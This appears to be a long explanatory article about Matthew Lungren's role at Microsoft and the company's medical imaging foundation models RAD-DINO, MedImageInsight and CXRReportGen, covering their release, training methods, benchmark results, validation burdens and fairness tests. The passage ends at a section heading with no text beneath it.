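# Matthew Lungren and Microsoft's medical imaging foundation models

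## Lungren's role and the 2024 release of imaging models on Azure

Matthew Lungren is a radiologist and AI researcher who became Chief Scientific Officer of Microsoft Health and Life Sciences. He co-authored some of the research behind Microsoft's AI models for medical images and promoted the models to hospitals and software developers. Two of them, RAD-DINO and MedImageInsight, are image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other software can use. RAD-DINO handles chest X-rays and was trained on images without text, while MedImageInsight covers many kinds of medical image. A third model, BiomedParse, outlines structures in an image from a text prompt. Since October 2024, Microsoft has distributed models of this kind through its online model catalog, first in Azure AI Studio, which was later renamed Azure AI Foundry and is now Microsoft Foundry. The terms of use make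 customers responsible for determining whether a model works well enough for patients.

Lungren joined the Stanford radiology faculty in 2014 and led a pediatric interventional radiology service, which treats children using needles and catheters guided by live imaging, according to Stanford's faculty biography, *Matthew Lungren*. He also co-founded and co-directed the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI), and left the full-time faculty in 2021. He then appears to have worked in business development at Amazon Web Services before moving to Microsoft, based on an older Microsoft staff biography, also titled *Matthew Lungren*. This Week Health's *Matt Lungren MD* lists one of his early titles there as Chief Medical Information Officer of Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary that makes radiology reporting software.

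Lungren seems to have since left Microsoft. On August 19, 2026, Eon (2026), a company whose software identifies incidental findings in radiology reports and tracks the follow-up, appointed him to its board. Eon and Stanford both use the past tense for his Microsoft jobs as Chief Scientific Officer and later AI Technical Advisor in the Office of the CTO, but neither says when he left. Microsoft's undated author page, *Matthew Lungren, MD, MPH posts*, still lists his old title. Lungren remains an adjunct professor at Stanford and practises part-time at the University of California, San Francisco.

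### From one chest X-ray to a score

Most radiology AI tools do one narrow job, as Healthcare Innovation's *How Foundation Models Could Transform Radiology AI* points out. A hospital that wants software to detect collapsed lungs, fluid around the lung and broken ribs may need three models, and somebody has to collect labelled images for each. A foundation model is meant to avoid repeating most of that work. Its makers train it once on broad data, and others then adapt it to many tasks.

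A computer stores a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values, perhaps a million of them. The encoder turns this grid into a much shorter list of numbers, say a thousand, called the image's embedding. No single number has to correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. The embedding is useful because similar images get similar lists, so X-rays that show fluid around the lung tend to end up near one another.

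A small classifier then reads the embedding. In its simplest form it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here z is the embedding, w the list of weights and b the constant. If the embedding had only three numbers, (0.8, −0.1, 0.5), and the weights were (2, 1, 1) and the constant −1, the total would be 1.6 − 0.1 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.0, which gives a score of 0.73. Training the classifier means finding weights that produce high scores for X-rays that radiologists have labelled as showing fluid, and low scores for the rest. The encoder doesn't change. To detect collapsed lungs, a developer trains a second set of weights and applies it to the same embedding.

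MedImageInsight's image encoder has 360 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to Microsoft's *Premium Healthcare AI models*, while a classifier like the one above, on an embedding of a thousand numbers, has 1,001. Training the classifier usually takes far fewer labelled images and far less computing, so one generalist encoder could replace many separate models. The review *Foundation models for radiology* describes the smaller need for local data as a main attraction, particularly for under-resourced centers. However, the classifier can use only the information that the encoder has kept. If the encoder gives a faint fracture the same embedding as an intact rib, no choice of weights will let the classifier distinguish them.

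When the small classifier isn't good enough, a developer can fine-tune the existing model by training it further on data for one task. AuntMinnie's *Are foundation models the future for AI in radiology?* reports that Bizzo, a conference speaker, said fine-tuning usually gives highly accurate results but takes computing power and labelled data. Bizzo also cited the risk of overfitting, where the model picks up quirks of its training images and does worse on new ones.

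### What the test scores measure

Two kinds of test are common for these models. A held-out test uses images that developers set aside from the training dataset. External validation uses data from hospitals or datasets that played no part in training. Held-out tests are much easier to pass because their images share scanners, patients and labelling habits with the training images. According to AlphaGalileo's research news release *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026), performance can deteriorate when any of these change, and the evidence for imaging foundation models still comes largely from public benchmarks and records of past patients.

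The usual measure for classification is the AUC. For detecting fluid on X-rays, for example, it is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with fluid than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. When a test covers several categories, the mean AUC (mAUC) is the average across them. The AUC is of limited use to a hospital because it involves no cut-off, and the hospital has to decide at what score the software should flag a case. For a given cut-off, sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of normal cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

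Outlines are scored with a different measure, the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and reference outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. If the model marks 100 pixels as tumor, the radiologist marks 120, and 88 pixels overlap, the Dice score is 176 / 220, or 0.8. In some papers the score is multiplied by 100, so this result would appear as 80.

### The release, from July 2024 to June 2026

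Microsoft (2024) announced on July 24 that it would develop, test and validate imaging foundation models with Mass General Brigham and with the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health and its health system, UW Health. The partners meant to bring the results into PowerScribe, the Nuance reporting software that most US radiologists use, subject to regulatory approval. Keith Dreyer, chief data science officer at Mass General Brigham, said healthcare leaders needed to "carefully and responsibly develop and evaluate such tools". He also expected that fine-tuning on the hospital group's own records could shorten the development of medical-device software. Peter Durlach, a corporate vice president, spoke for Microsoft, and the announcement does not mention Lungren.

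On October 10, 2024, Lungren introduced three models in a Microsoft post under his byline, *Unlocking next-generation AI capabilities with healthcare AI models* (2024). MedImageInsight produces embeddings for classification and image search, and the post suggested using it to route scans to specialists and flag possible abnormalities for review. MedImageParse, the catalog's version of BiomedParse, outlines organs and tumors. CXRReportGen drafts a written report from a chest X-ray and marks its findings on the image. Outside partners, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the pathology company Paige, also contributed models. In *Advancements in Healthcare AI models*, a post on Microsoft's healthcare blog, Sangani (2025) counted 18 open-source models in the launch collection and more than 30 by June 2025.

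Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, covered the imaging models together with a service for building AI agents and a documentation tool for nurses. It repeated Microsoft's main selling point, that hospitals could develop their own tools without the data and computing needed to build a model from scratch. It also noted that some experts and lawmakers were raising questions about the safe and equitable use of healthcare AI.

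Lungren took the same message to HLTH, a health industry conference that ran in Las Vegas from October 20 to 23. The abstract in HLTH's *Unlocking Next-generation AI Capabilities with Healthcare AI Models* (2024) repeats the October post nearly word for word on the datasets and computing power that had held healthcare organizations back. It has nothing on validation. (It also gives Lungren's title as Chief Data Science Officer.)

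Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action*, a post written for the company's Ignite conference in November 2025, dates the release to "spring 2024". This looks like a mistake, because Lungren's post announced the launch in October and Microsoft elsewhere places the release of all three models at HLTH 2024.

The next batch of models came on March 7, 2025, when Lungren (2025) described Microsoft's announcements at HIMSS, a health technology conference, in *Expanding Healthcare AI Models to New Modalities and Capabilities*. Microsoft added RAD-DINO, a 3D version of MedImageParse, and models for pathology slides, electrocardiograms and proteins to the catalog. It also added a fine-tuning service for MedImageInsight, which Lungren recommended even to developers with small, specialized datasets.

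As evidence of what MedImageInsight could do, Lungren quoted Alan McMillan, a radiology professor at the University of Wisconsin. McMillan's group had set the cut-off so that the model caught 99% of abnormal chest X-rays, and found that it could then reduce radiologists' workload on normal cases by 42%. This probably means a specificity of 42%. If a department took 1,000 chest X-rays and 300 were abnormal, the model would flag 703 of them (297 abnormal and 406 normal) and clear the other 297, including 3 abnormal ones. Radiologists might skip the cleared X-rays or leave them until last, which would meaningfully reduce their workload if the result holds up elsewhere. Lungren didn't say how many X-rays the group used or where they came from, so a reader can't tell whether this was a held-out test or external validation.

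Most recently, Microsoft introduced commercial versions of the models, MedImageInsight Premium and CXRReportGen Premium, at Ignite. It described them as "now available", but its product page, *Premium Healthcare AI models*, dates their private preview, for which customers have to apply, to June 2026. Neither the announcement nor the product page mentions Lungren. Anyone can download the original models' weights and run them, but the premium weights are closed, so customers send images to Microsoft's servers. They pay $0.67 per thousand images for MedImageInsight Premium or $2.18 per thousand for CXRReportGen Premium. Microsoft claims better accuracy for both and offers terms that hospital IT departments tend to ask for, such as a service-level agreement and a contract that covers patient data under US privacy law.

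By Microsoft's estimates, the paid version is cheaper for a typical customer. Microsoft estimates that running the open CXRReportGen around the clock on two graphics processors costs about $64,000 a year, and that the paid version would cost the same at roughly 39 million images a year. That figure matches the paid version's price after a 25% discount. At list price, the break-even is about 29 million images, still far more than the 1 to 10 million chest X-rays a year that Microsoft assumes for a typical customer. The prices are planning targets and may change.

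### Who has to validate

The catalog opens with a warning from Microsoft that it did not design or intend the models for clinical use "as-is", or for diagnosis or treatment, and that their performance for such purposes has not been established. Users bear "sole responsibility" for verifying outputs, building a model into any medical product, complying with the law and obtaining clearances. Lungren's March 2025 post includes nearly the same text. The October 2024 post ends with a disclaimer that customers must test whether a tool is fit for its intended use.

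Under the heading "Resources are no longer a barrier to innovation" in the October post, Lungren wrote that health organizations struggle to find time and money to experiment with AI, and he offered free pretrained models as the answer. This is reasonable for a prototype, since the encoder already exists and the missing piece may be small. But under the disclaimer, the customer must still bear the cost of showing that the prototype is safe for patients. In a Microsoft podcast, *Healthcare Innovation to Impact*, Lungren spoke of having put advanced AI "into the hands of developers and clinicians around the world". This doesn't contradict the terms, since clinicians can use research tools, but a listener could easily conclude that the tools were ready for clinical use.

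The gap is widest with the premium models. Microsoft heads their description "Production-ready models" but then repeats the exclusions: the models are not for clinical use as-is, their performance for diagnosis has not been established, and the user bears sole responsibility. In a table comparing the open and premium versions, Microsoft says the premium line is meant to support care teams at scale, yet it limits both versions to research and model development. "Production-ready" makes sense only as a software term. Microsoft takes responsibility for the service's availability and security and for the model's governance, but not for whether a draft report is correct.

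There is a decent case for dividing the work this way. MedImageInsight outputs an embedding, which can't itself be right or wrong about a patient. Sensitivity and specificity can be measured only after a customer has chosen a task, trained a classifier and set a cut-off, and no supplier can test every combination in advance. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration clear a device for a stated use, which an encoder on its own doesn't have. The share of abnormal X-rays among those the model clears also depends on the local patients, so a hospital would have to calculate it whatever Microsoft had tested. If McMillan's percentages held in an emergency department where 600 of 1,000 chest X-rays were abnormal, the model would miss 6 and clear 168 normal ones, so about one in 29 of the cleared X-rays would be abnormal, compared with the earlier figure of one in 99.

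The argument is much weaker for CXRReportGen, which only drafts reports from chest X-rays. Because the task is specific, Microsoft could study how often radiologists at several outside hospitals have to correct the drafts. For the premium version, it instead cites an internal evaluation on its own held-out chest X-rays.

The customer, however, may be unable to do the validation. If a hospital checks the 99% sensitivity on 300 abnormal X-rays and the model misses 3, the true figure could still plausibly lie anywhere between about 97% and 99.8%. For a finding that appears in one X-ray in a hundred, collecting 300 cases means searching about 30,000 X-rays, which radiologists must label. Mass General Brigham has the archive and its own AI business, but the under-resourced centers that stand to gain most from a ready-made encoder are the least likely to have either.

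Microsoft reports that after the 2024 release, customers consistently said that running the hardware, maintaining the infrastructure and validating outputs were outside most organizations' core competency. Microsoft responded with the premium service, which takes over the hardware and maintenance. Customers are still responsible for validation, and step three of the onboarding instructions is to test the model on their own evaluation set. Microsoft offers free software for this, the Healthcare AI Model Evaluator, which lets a hospital build tests and have human experts or other AI models grade the answers. The hospital still has to supply the labelled cases and the radiologists' time.

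Eon lists clinical evaluation among the subjects of Lungren's more than 250 papers, but he wrote less about it in his Microsoft posts on the imaging models. In the March 2025 post, he welcomed a public leaderboard from Stanford that compares healthcare models on real clinical data, and argued that it would bring "much-needed transparency". A leaderboard helps a hospital choose between models, but it can't show how the chosen one will perform on that hospital's scanners. According to Stanford, Lungren's current research includes prospective evaluation, which means testing AI on patients as they arrive instead of on old records. That is closer to what the terms require of customers. De Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and Tsakou propose a network of institutions that continuously validate and retrain models, so that no single hospital has to do it alone.

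Even a validated model leaves radiologists with work to do. Curtis Langlotz, who now directs the Stanford center that Lungren co-founded, warned in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are false. He was discussing such software in general, but his point applies to the Wisconsin example, where 406 of the 703 flags were false. Microsoft's premium terms reduce the saving further, because they require a qualified clinician "in the loop on every patient-affecting decision", and leaving an X-ray unread because a model scored it as normal is surely such a decision. A radiologist would therefore still have to look at the 294 normal X-rays that the model cleared, and any time saved would have to come from reading them faster.

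## RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder trained without text

Many medical image encoders learn from pairs of X-rays and radiology reports through contrastive training. This method adjusts an image encoder and a text encoder until each X-ray's embedding is close to that of its own report and far from those of other reports. It needs no labels beyond the reports radiologists already write. In *Exploring Scalable Medical Image Encoders Beyond Text Supervision* (2024), Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues argued that this training can discard useful detail, because a report covers only part of what an image shows. Lungren was one of the paper's 15 authors.

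Radiologists often describe healthy patients' X-rays with a stock phrase such as "No cardiopulmonary process". The patients differ in build, bones and heart size, but training on paired reports pulls their embeddings towards the same text and so rewards the encoder for ignoring those differences. Side views are also a problem because they share a report with the frontal view, and many of the findings in it aren't clearly visible from the side. RAD-DINO learns from images alone, so it can also use X-rays that come without reports. These are easier to obtain because privacy concerns limit the release of paired data.

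### How RAD-DINO learns from images

The researchers started from DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder that Meta had trained on 142 million images, and continued its training on chest X-rays. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same X-ray. The teacher gets large crops, at least half as wide as the image, while the student also gets small ones. Training adjusts the student so that its embedding of a small crop matches the teacher's embedding of a large one.

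The teacher changes only by slowly following the student. After each step, every parameter in the teacher moves slightly towards the student's value:

teacher ← m × teacher + (1 − m) × student

m is a number just below 1. If m were 0.99 and a parameter were 2.00 in the teacher and 3.00 in the student, the teacher's value would move to 2.01. The teacher is therefore a running average of earlier students, which makes it a steadier target. The two networks could match perfectly by giving every X-ray the same embedding. To prevent this, DINOv2 processes their outputs differently and adds a term that spreads the embeddings apart.

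The encoder divides an X-ray of 518 by 518 pixels into 1,369 square patches and computes features for each patch, as well as an embedding for the whole image. The second training objective hides some patches from the student, which must predict the teacher's features for them.

RAD-DINO has 87 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 838,000 chest X-rays from five public datasets and one private one, for 60,000 steps of 640 images each. Just over half of the X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two public datasets that Lungren helped create. The developers used larger crops and less blurring than is standard for DINOv2, because many findings on an X-ray depend on texture and context.

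To measure what predicting hidden patches contributes, the researchers trained another version of the encoder without hiding any patches. They then used a linear head with only 769 parameters to outline structures from each version's patch features. For pneumothorax, the air around a collapsed lung, the Dice score was 53.4 (out of 100) with hidden patches and 35.8 without. The scores were 63.0 and 41.3 for chest tubes, but much closer for whole lungs, at 95.9 and 91.3. Matching crops seems to teach the encoder large shapes fairly well, but predicting hidden patches seems to teach it the local texture needed to outline thin or faint structures.

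### Results against encoders trained with reports

The main test was a linear probe. The researchers froze each encoder and trained only a linear classifier, like the one for lung fluid described earlier, on its embeddings. Because such a classifier is so simple, its score mostly reflects what the embeddings contain.

They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged X-rays that show the finding, and recall is the same as sensitivity. Lowering the cut-off for flagging an X-ray raises recall and usually reduces precision. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, given here out of 100. Random guessing scores about the percentage of X-rays that show the finding, so scores for rare findings tend to be low.

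The table compares RAD-DINO with two encoders trained with text. MRM, the best rival in every row, learned from masked images and reports. BiomedCLIP used contrastive training on 15 million images and captions from research articles.

| Finding and dataset | RAD-DINO | MRM | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven findings, VinDr-CXR | 52.8 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| Pneumothorax, CANDID-PTX | 80.1 | 74.9 | 60.4 |
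| Chest tubes, CANDID-PTX | 90.8 | 58.2 | 46.4 |
| Rib fractures, CANDID-PTX | 13.4 | 12.2 | 8.1 |
| Pneumonia, RSNA-Pneumonia | 71.0 | 71.4 | 68.4 |

The result for chest tubes fits the thesis well, since reports often leave out medical devices, as *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) notes. That paper found that RAD-DINO classified lines and tubes as well as MedImageInsight did. RAD-DINO also benefits from higher-resolution input, taking images 518 pixels wide compared with 224 for BiomedCLIP. But a 224-pixel version still beat the contrastive encoders on CANDID-PTX.

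The results for individual findings in VinDr-CXR fit this pattern. RAD-DINO did much better than MRM on pulmonary fibrosis (59.4 against 47.1), which fewer than 1% of MRM's training reports mention. It did worse on enlarged hearts (69.9 against 79.7), probably because hearts have clear borders and radiologists describe them well.

The case against using reports at all is weaker. RAD-DINO performed about as well as MRM on VinDr-CXR when trained on a similar number of images. Its small overall lead therefore seems to come from additional images, although the method does have the advantage of being able to use images without reports.

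RAD-DINO was not trained on VinDr-CXR or CANDID-PTX, so the tests on those datasets count as external validation of the encoder. The authors also call RSNA-Pneumonia external, but its images come from ChestX-ray14, a public dataset that RAD-DINO had trained on in full, though without labels. In all three tests, the linear classifiers were trained on images from one dataset and tested on held-out images from the same dataset. A hospital that used one of these trained classifiers on its own images could therefore see lower scores.

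The researchers also connected the frozen encoders to a language model, Vicuna-7B, and trained it to write the findings section of a report from 146,909 MIMIC-CXR images. They compared the generated reports with the radiologists' for 14 findings, using F1, a score that balances precision and recall. RAD-DINO scored 31.9 out of 100 on MIMIC-CXR, against 28.4 for the best rival, BioViL-T. On IU-Xray, a dataset that neither RAD-DINO nor the language model was trained on, it scored 25.5 against 20.2, though other encoders did slightly better on word overlap. A control version of RAD-DINO trained only on MIMIC-CXR, with about as many images as BioViL-T, scored 31.5 on MIMIC-CXR. This is better evidence for the method than the comparison with MRM, but all these scores are low for a draft that a radiologist would have to correct.

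Outlining structures was harder for a frozen encoder. A much larger decoder, with 39 million parameters, raised RAD-DINO's Dice score for pneumothorax to 65.8, but a U-Net, a network designed for outlining and trained end to end on the task, scored 73.5. For lungs, RAD-DINO scored 98.0 and the U-Net 98.3.

### Patient sex and other shortcuts

The authors also tested whether the embeddings contain facts that reports usually omit. They trained linear classifiers to predict patients' characteristics from the embeddings of 60,100 MIMIC-CXR images that radiologists had reported as showing no findings. With RAD-DINO, the classifier got the patient's sex right 99.6% of the time, compared with 86.0% for BiomedCLIP and 75.1% for BioViL-T. RAD-DINO also did best on age, weight, body mass index and ethnicity.

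In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), the AUC for predicting sex on CheXpert was 1.00 with RAD-DINO and 0.98 with DINOv2, the general-purpose encoder RAD-DINO started from. RAD-DINO had already trained on MIMIC-CXR, but this probably doesn't explain the result, since DINOv2 did nearly as well. Sex is apparently easy to read from a chest X-ray unless an encoder's training discards that information.

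Pérez-García and colleagues regard this as useful clinical information. Radiologists take age and sex into account, and the same abnormality may be more worrying in one age group than another. But a disease classifier can use it too. If most pneumothorax cases in the training data are men, training might produce weights that add 0.5 to the total for every man. In the earlier example, a total of 1.0 gave a score of 0.73. If that patient was a woman, a man with the same signs of disease would have a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. With a cut-off of 0.8, the software would flag only the man.

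The paper's fairness appendix doesn't settle this, because it compares ethnic groups rather than men and women, and covers lung outlines and generated reports rather than disease classification. The authors found no sign that RAD-DINO was less fair than the encoders it was compared with. In report generation, all three encoders did worst for Asian patients. RAD-DINO had the highest average word overlap, 24.6, against 23.1 for BiomedCLIP, but both scored 16.6 for Asian patients.

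In a much larger independent test, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine frozen encoders, including RAD-DINO. Within each of two hospitals, none of the classifiers had a significant difference in AUC between race groups. With one cut-off for everyone, though, false positive rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 classifiers at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 at the other, by a median of 6. The same pattern appeared even with an untrained encoder with random parameters. Replacing RAD-DINO with an encoder that captures less about race would therefore probably not remove the difference. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the cut-off for each group before retraining anything.

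Classifiers can also use signs of medical treatment as a shortcut. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which Lungren co-authored, used an image generator to edit X-rays and test classifiers for such shortcuts. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so the researchers erased the pneumothorax from X-rays and kept the drain. One classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% on ordinary held-out images to 17.9% on the edited ones. Another, with better training data, fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, which suggests that flaws in the editing weren't the main cause of the first classifier's drop. The method requires somebody to guess the shortcut first, and an edit may change more than intended. RadEdit didn't test RAD-DINO, but the failing classifier had trained on CANDID-PTX, where only about 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. RAD-DINO's pneumothorax score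 of 80.1 comes from the same dataset, and since its embeddings capture chest tubes so well, part of that score may reflect drains.

### The public weights and later tests

RAD-DINO handles only chest X-rays. Because it was trained without text, it can't find images from a written description or classify them without a trained classifier, both of which some contrastive encoders can do.

The weights Microsoft released publicly differ from those in the paper, so the published scores may not apply to them exactly. Microsoft trained the public version without the 90,000 private X-rays but with more images from MIMIC-CXR. The model card cited in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) lists 368,960 MIMIC-CXR images, compared with 210,491 in the paper. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) puts the public version's total at 882,775 images, slightly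 more than the original's.

The large public training set also makes the encoder hard to test fairly. Lotfinia and colleagues compared their chest X-ray test set with Microsoft's list of training images and found that 91% of the test images (114,625 of 125,992) were on it. RAD-DINO saw these images without labels, so it couldn't have memorised the diagnoses, but testing on them still isn't external validation.

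Newer encoders appear to have overtaken RAD-DINO on some tasks. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) introduced CheXFound, a larger encoder that beat RAD-DINO in linear probes on five datasets. *RadJEPA* (2026) reports that its encoder, which is about the same size as RAD-DINO, scored highest in almost every comparison in one set of tests, with RAD-DINO usually second. Both results come from the newer encoders' own developers. In *CANDOR* (2026), a comparison of encoders on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the older DenseNet-121 had a higher AUC than RAD-DINO. RAD-DINO still looks strong for its size, but the label "state of the art" describes its standing as of 2024.

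### CXRReportGen

Microsoft's report-writing model, CXRReportGen, is not built on RAD-DINO. Its model card, Microsoft's *CxrReportGen*, lists a BiomedCLIP encoder and a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. The card mentions the "same framework as MAIRA-2", but that research model uses a version of RAD-DINO, according to Microsoft's *Model Card for MAIRA-2*, so its results don't apply to CXRReportGen. CXRReportGen can take current and earlier X-rays, the earlier report and the reason for the examination. In *Fine-Tuning Healthcare AI Models*, a post on Microsoft's healthcare blog, jamesonmerkow (2025) tested it on PadChest, a public Spanish dataset, but didn't explain how the training and test images were kept apart. Fine-tuning raised the F1 for findings from 43.4 to 53.1, but only from 38.5 to 40.0 for a narrower set of five findings. The overlap in two-word phrases rose from 1.8 to 13.1, so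 much of the improvement was in imitating PadChest's terse style. Microsoft gives the same percentage gains for CXRReportGen Premium, along with a training set of PadChest's size, but attributes the gains to a proprietary test set. It also describes the premium model as BiomedCLIP with Phi-3-Mini, whereas the catalog card, Microsoft's *CxrReportGen-Premium*, says it is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Customers therefore can't be sure which model the advertised gains describe or what data they come from.

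## MedImageInsight, one encoder for many kinds of medical image

MedImageInsight was trained on about 3.8 million images of many kinds, each with a label, caption or report, whereas RAD-DINO was trained only on chest X-rays. Microsoft intends MedImageInsight as a general encoder for X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, skin photographs, tissue slides and images of the retina. Codella, Jin and colleagues (2024) described its design and first results in *MedImageInsight*, with Lungren as a co-senior author.

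The amount of training data varied enormously across the paper's 14 imaging domains. The task of recognising seven views of the heart on ultrasound had 100 training images, which the team found through Bing. The task of using tissue slides to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes had 262,144. Almost half the training images came from proprietary datasets that outsiders can't inspect. Training took about five days on 64 graphics processors.

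### Matching images with texts and labels

MedImageInsight combines a 360-million-parameter image encoder with a 252-million-parameter text encoder. Both produce embeddings of the same length, so software can compare an image directly with a text. The model is trained contrastively, using a rule for what counts as a match from UniCL, a method that Yang, Li and colleagues developed for ordinary photographs in *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space* (2022).

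Each training step takes a batch of images with their texts. Let uᵢ be the embedding of image i and vⱼ the embedding of text j, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity, uᵢ·vⱼ, is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The image-to-text part of the loss, which training tries to make small, is:

L = −Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σₖ∈P(i) log [ exp(τ uᵢ·vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(τ uᵢ·vⱼ) ]

P(i) is the set of texts in the batch that share image i's label, and |P(i)| is the number of texts in that set. The fraction is text k's share of the image's total similarity to all the texts, and τ controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects that share. A second term does the same from text to image, and the full loss is the sum of the two.

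CLIP, the best-known method of this kind, treats only an image's own text as a match, so its loss rewards separating two descriptions of the same disease, which UniCL's loss penalises. Suppose a batch contains two photographs of psoriasis, with differently worded captions, and one of a melanoma. For the first photograph, let the exponential be 4 for each psoriasis caption and 2 for the melanoma caption. The shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and both methods give a loss of −log 0.4, or 0.92. If training pushes the other psoriasis caption away until its exponential is 1, CLIP's loss falls to 0.56, because the photograph's own caption now has a larger share. UniCL's loss rises to 1.25, because it averages over both psoriasis captions.

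UniCL suits medical data, much of which comes as images sorted into categories. It doesn't help with free-text reports, because each image-text pair gets its own label and UniCL then reduces to CLIP. If two healthy patients' X-ray reports are worded differently, each X-ray still counts as a mismatch for the other patient's report.

### Text prompts, similar cases and transparency

The model can classify images in two ways without further training. In one, a developer writes a short text prompt for each category, such as "x-ray chest anteroposterior Pneumothorax", and the software scores an image by its similarity to each prompt.

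Nearest-neighbour search finds the images in a labelled database that are most similar to the new one and uses their labels to score it. Codella and colleagues used 20 neighbours and weighted each by its similarity to the new image. Suppose there are only five neighbours, of which two show a pneumothorax, with similarities of 0.92 and 0.88, and three are normal, with similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.84. The score for pneumothorax is the sum of its two similarities divided by the sum of all five, which is 1.80/4.39, or 0.41. Without weights it would be 2/5, or 0.40, so weighting hardly matters when the similarities are this close. A hospital can set a cut-off on this score as on any other.

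Codella and colleagues call the search "inherently" transparent because it can show a doctor the past cases behind a decision. This is somewhat useful, since a radiologist may notice that a neighbour has the wrong label or looks nothing like the new image, whereas a text-prompt score offers nothing to check. But the neighbours don't show why the encoder placed them close together. For example, a patient whose lung has re-expanded after a pneumothorax may still have a chest drain. If the drain dominates the embedding, the search may return X-rays of patients who have both a drain and a pneumothorax, which would seem to support the wrong diagnosis.

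The search also tends to be less accurate. The paper gives a mean AUC for both methods on 16 datasets, and the search scored lower on 14, tied on one and scored higher on one. The table shows some of the results.

| Test set | Categories | Text prompts | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, LT-CXR | 20 | 0.853 | 0.791 |
| Chest X-rays, Mass General Brigham | 80 | 0.937 | 0.839 |
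| Mammograms, RSNA | 4 | 0.934 | 0.843 |
| Lung CT, LIDC-IDRI | 4 | 0.767 | 0.718 |
| Breast ultrasound, BUSI | 3 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| Magnified skin images, ISIC2019 | 8 | 0.966 | 0.852 |
| Retinal photographs, ODIR-5K | 28 | 0.949 | 0.803 |

*MedHEB* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by a university team with no Microsoft authors, tested eight public models and the team's own on 107 search tasks from 54 datasets. On the 20 tasks that search for a similar image, MedImageInsight was the best of the public models, but its top result was correct only 44.7% of the time, compared with 34.7% for the runner-up. The benchmark accepts one designated answer per query, so some of the misses may have been clinically reasonable. Even so, a doctor shouldn't put much weight on a single "most similar case".

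MedImageInsight did much worse on other kinds of search. Its top result was correct 14.3% of the time when matching images to labels, and 10.7% when matching one type of scan to another, such as CT to MRI. Across all 107 tasks it averaged 21.8%, compared with 24.6% for Qwen3-VL-Embed-8B, a general-purpose model. MedImageInsight wasn't designed for some of these tasks, such as answering questions about an image.

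### What the 2024 results compare

Codella and colleagues claimed that MedImageInsight achieved state-of-the-art results on five public tasks and a mean AUC above 0.9 on most of the others. They also claimed expert-level performance in using hand X-rays to estimate bone age, a measure of a child's skeletal development. The model's average error was 6.2 months on a public dataset and 6.6 months on one from Mass General Brigham, compared with 7.3 months for experts.

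The expert figure comes from a 2018 paper that Lungren co-wrote, and Codella and colleagues used it for both datasets. For the Mass General Brigham set, at least, it must describe experts reading other X-rays, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the model beats experts there. That set has only 120 images, but it is an external validation because none of the hospital's bone age X-rays were in the training data. The result suggests that the model works about as well at a new hospital as on the public data.

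Almost all the other test sets in the main results are held-out parts of datasets that the encoder trained on. The exception is OCT2018, a set of 1,000 retinal scans, of which MedImageInsight classified 97.5% correctly. However, OCT2018 is an expansion of OCT2017, which supplied 83,484 training images, so the result is little evidence of how well the encoder would perform on scans from other clinics.

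The five state-of-the-art results appear to be one on chest X-rays, two on skin images and two on these closely related retinal datasets. For the skin images, the researchers recreated the earlier studies' method of choosing test images, but the images may differ. On LT-CXR, the chest X-ray dataset, the model's balanced accuracy, its rate of correct answers averaged over the 20 categories, was 0.422, up from a weak 0.294 for the earlier method. The mean AUC, which measures how well the model ranks X-rays for each finding, was 0.853, but a model can rank them fairly well and still usually choose the wrong finding.

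A fine-tuning test on three chest X-ray findings has a similar problem. MedImageInsight came within 0.005 AUC of ELIXR, a specialised Google model, on all three. But the researchers tested MedImageInsight on 13,980 images, while ELIXR's scores came from a test on 25,596 images and were read off a published graph with a ruler. The two models may well be about equally good, but this comparison isn't precise enough to detect a difference of 0.005.

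In PAD-UFES-20, a set of skin photographs, some patients had images in both the training and test sets, which could have inflated the score. When the researchers removed those patients from the test set, the mean AUC rose from 0.954 to 0.968, so the overlap had not inflated it.

The researchers also connected the encoder to a small text decoder to write chest X-ray reports. On MIMIC-CXR, the reports' F1 for 14 findings was 53.6 out of 100, compared with 49.1 when the same image encoder started from random parameters. Training on many kinds of image therefore helped modestly.

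### The Wisconsin test

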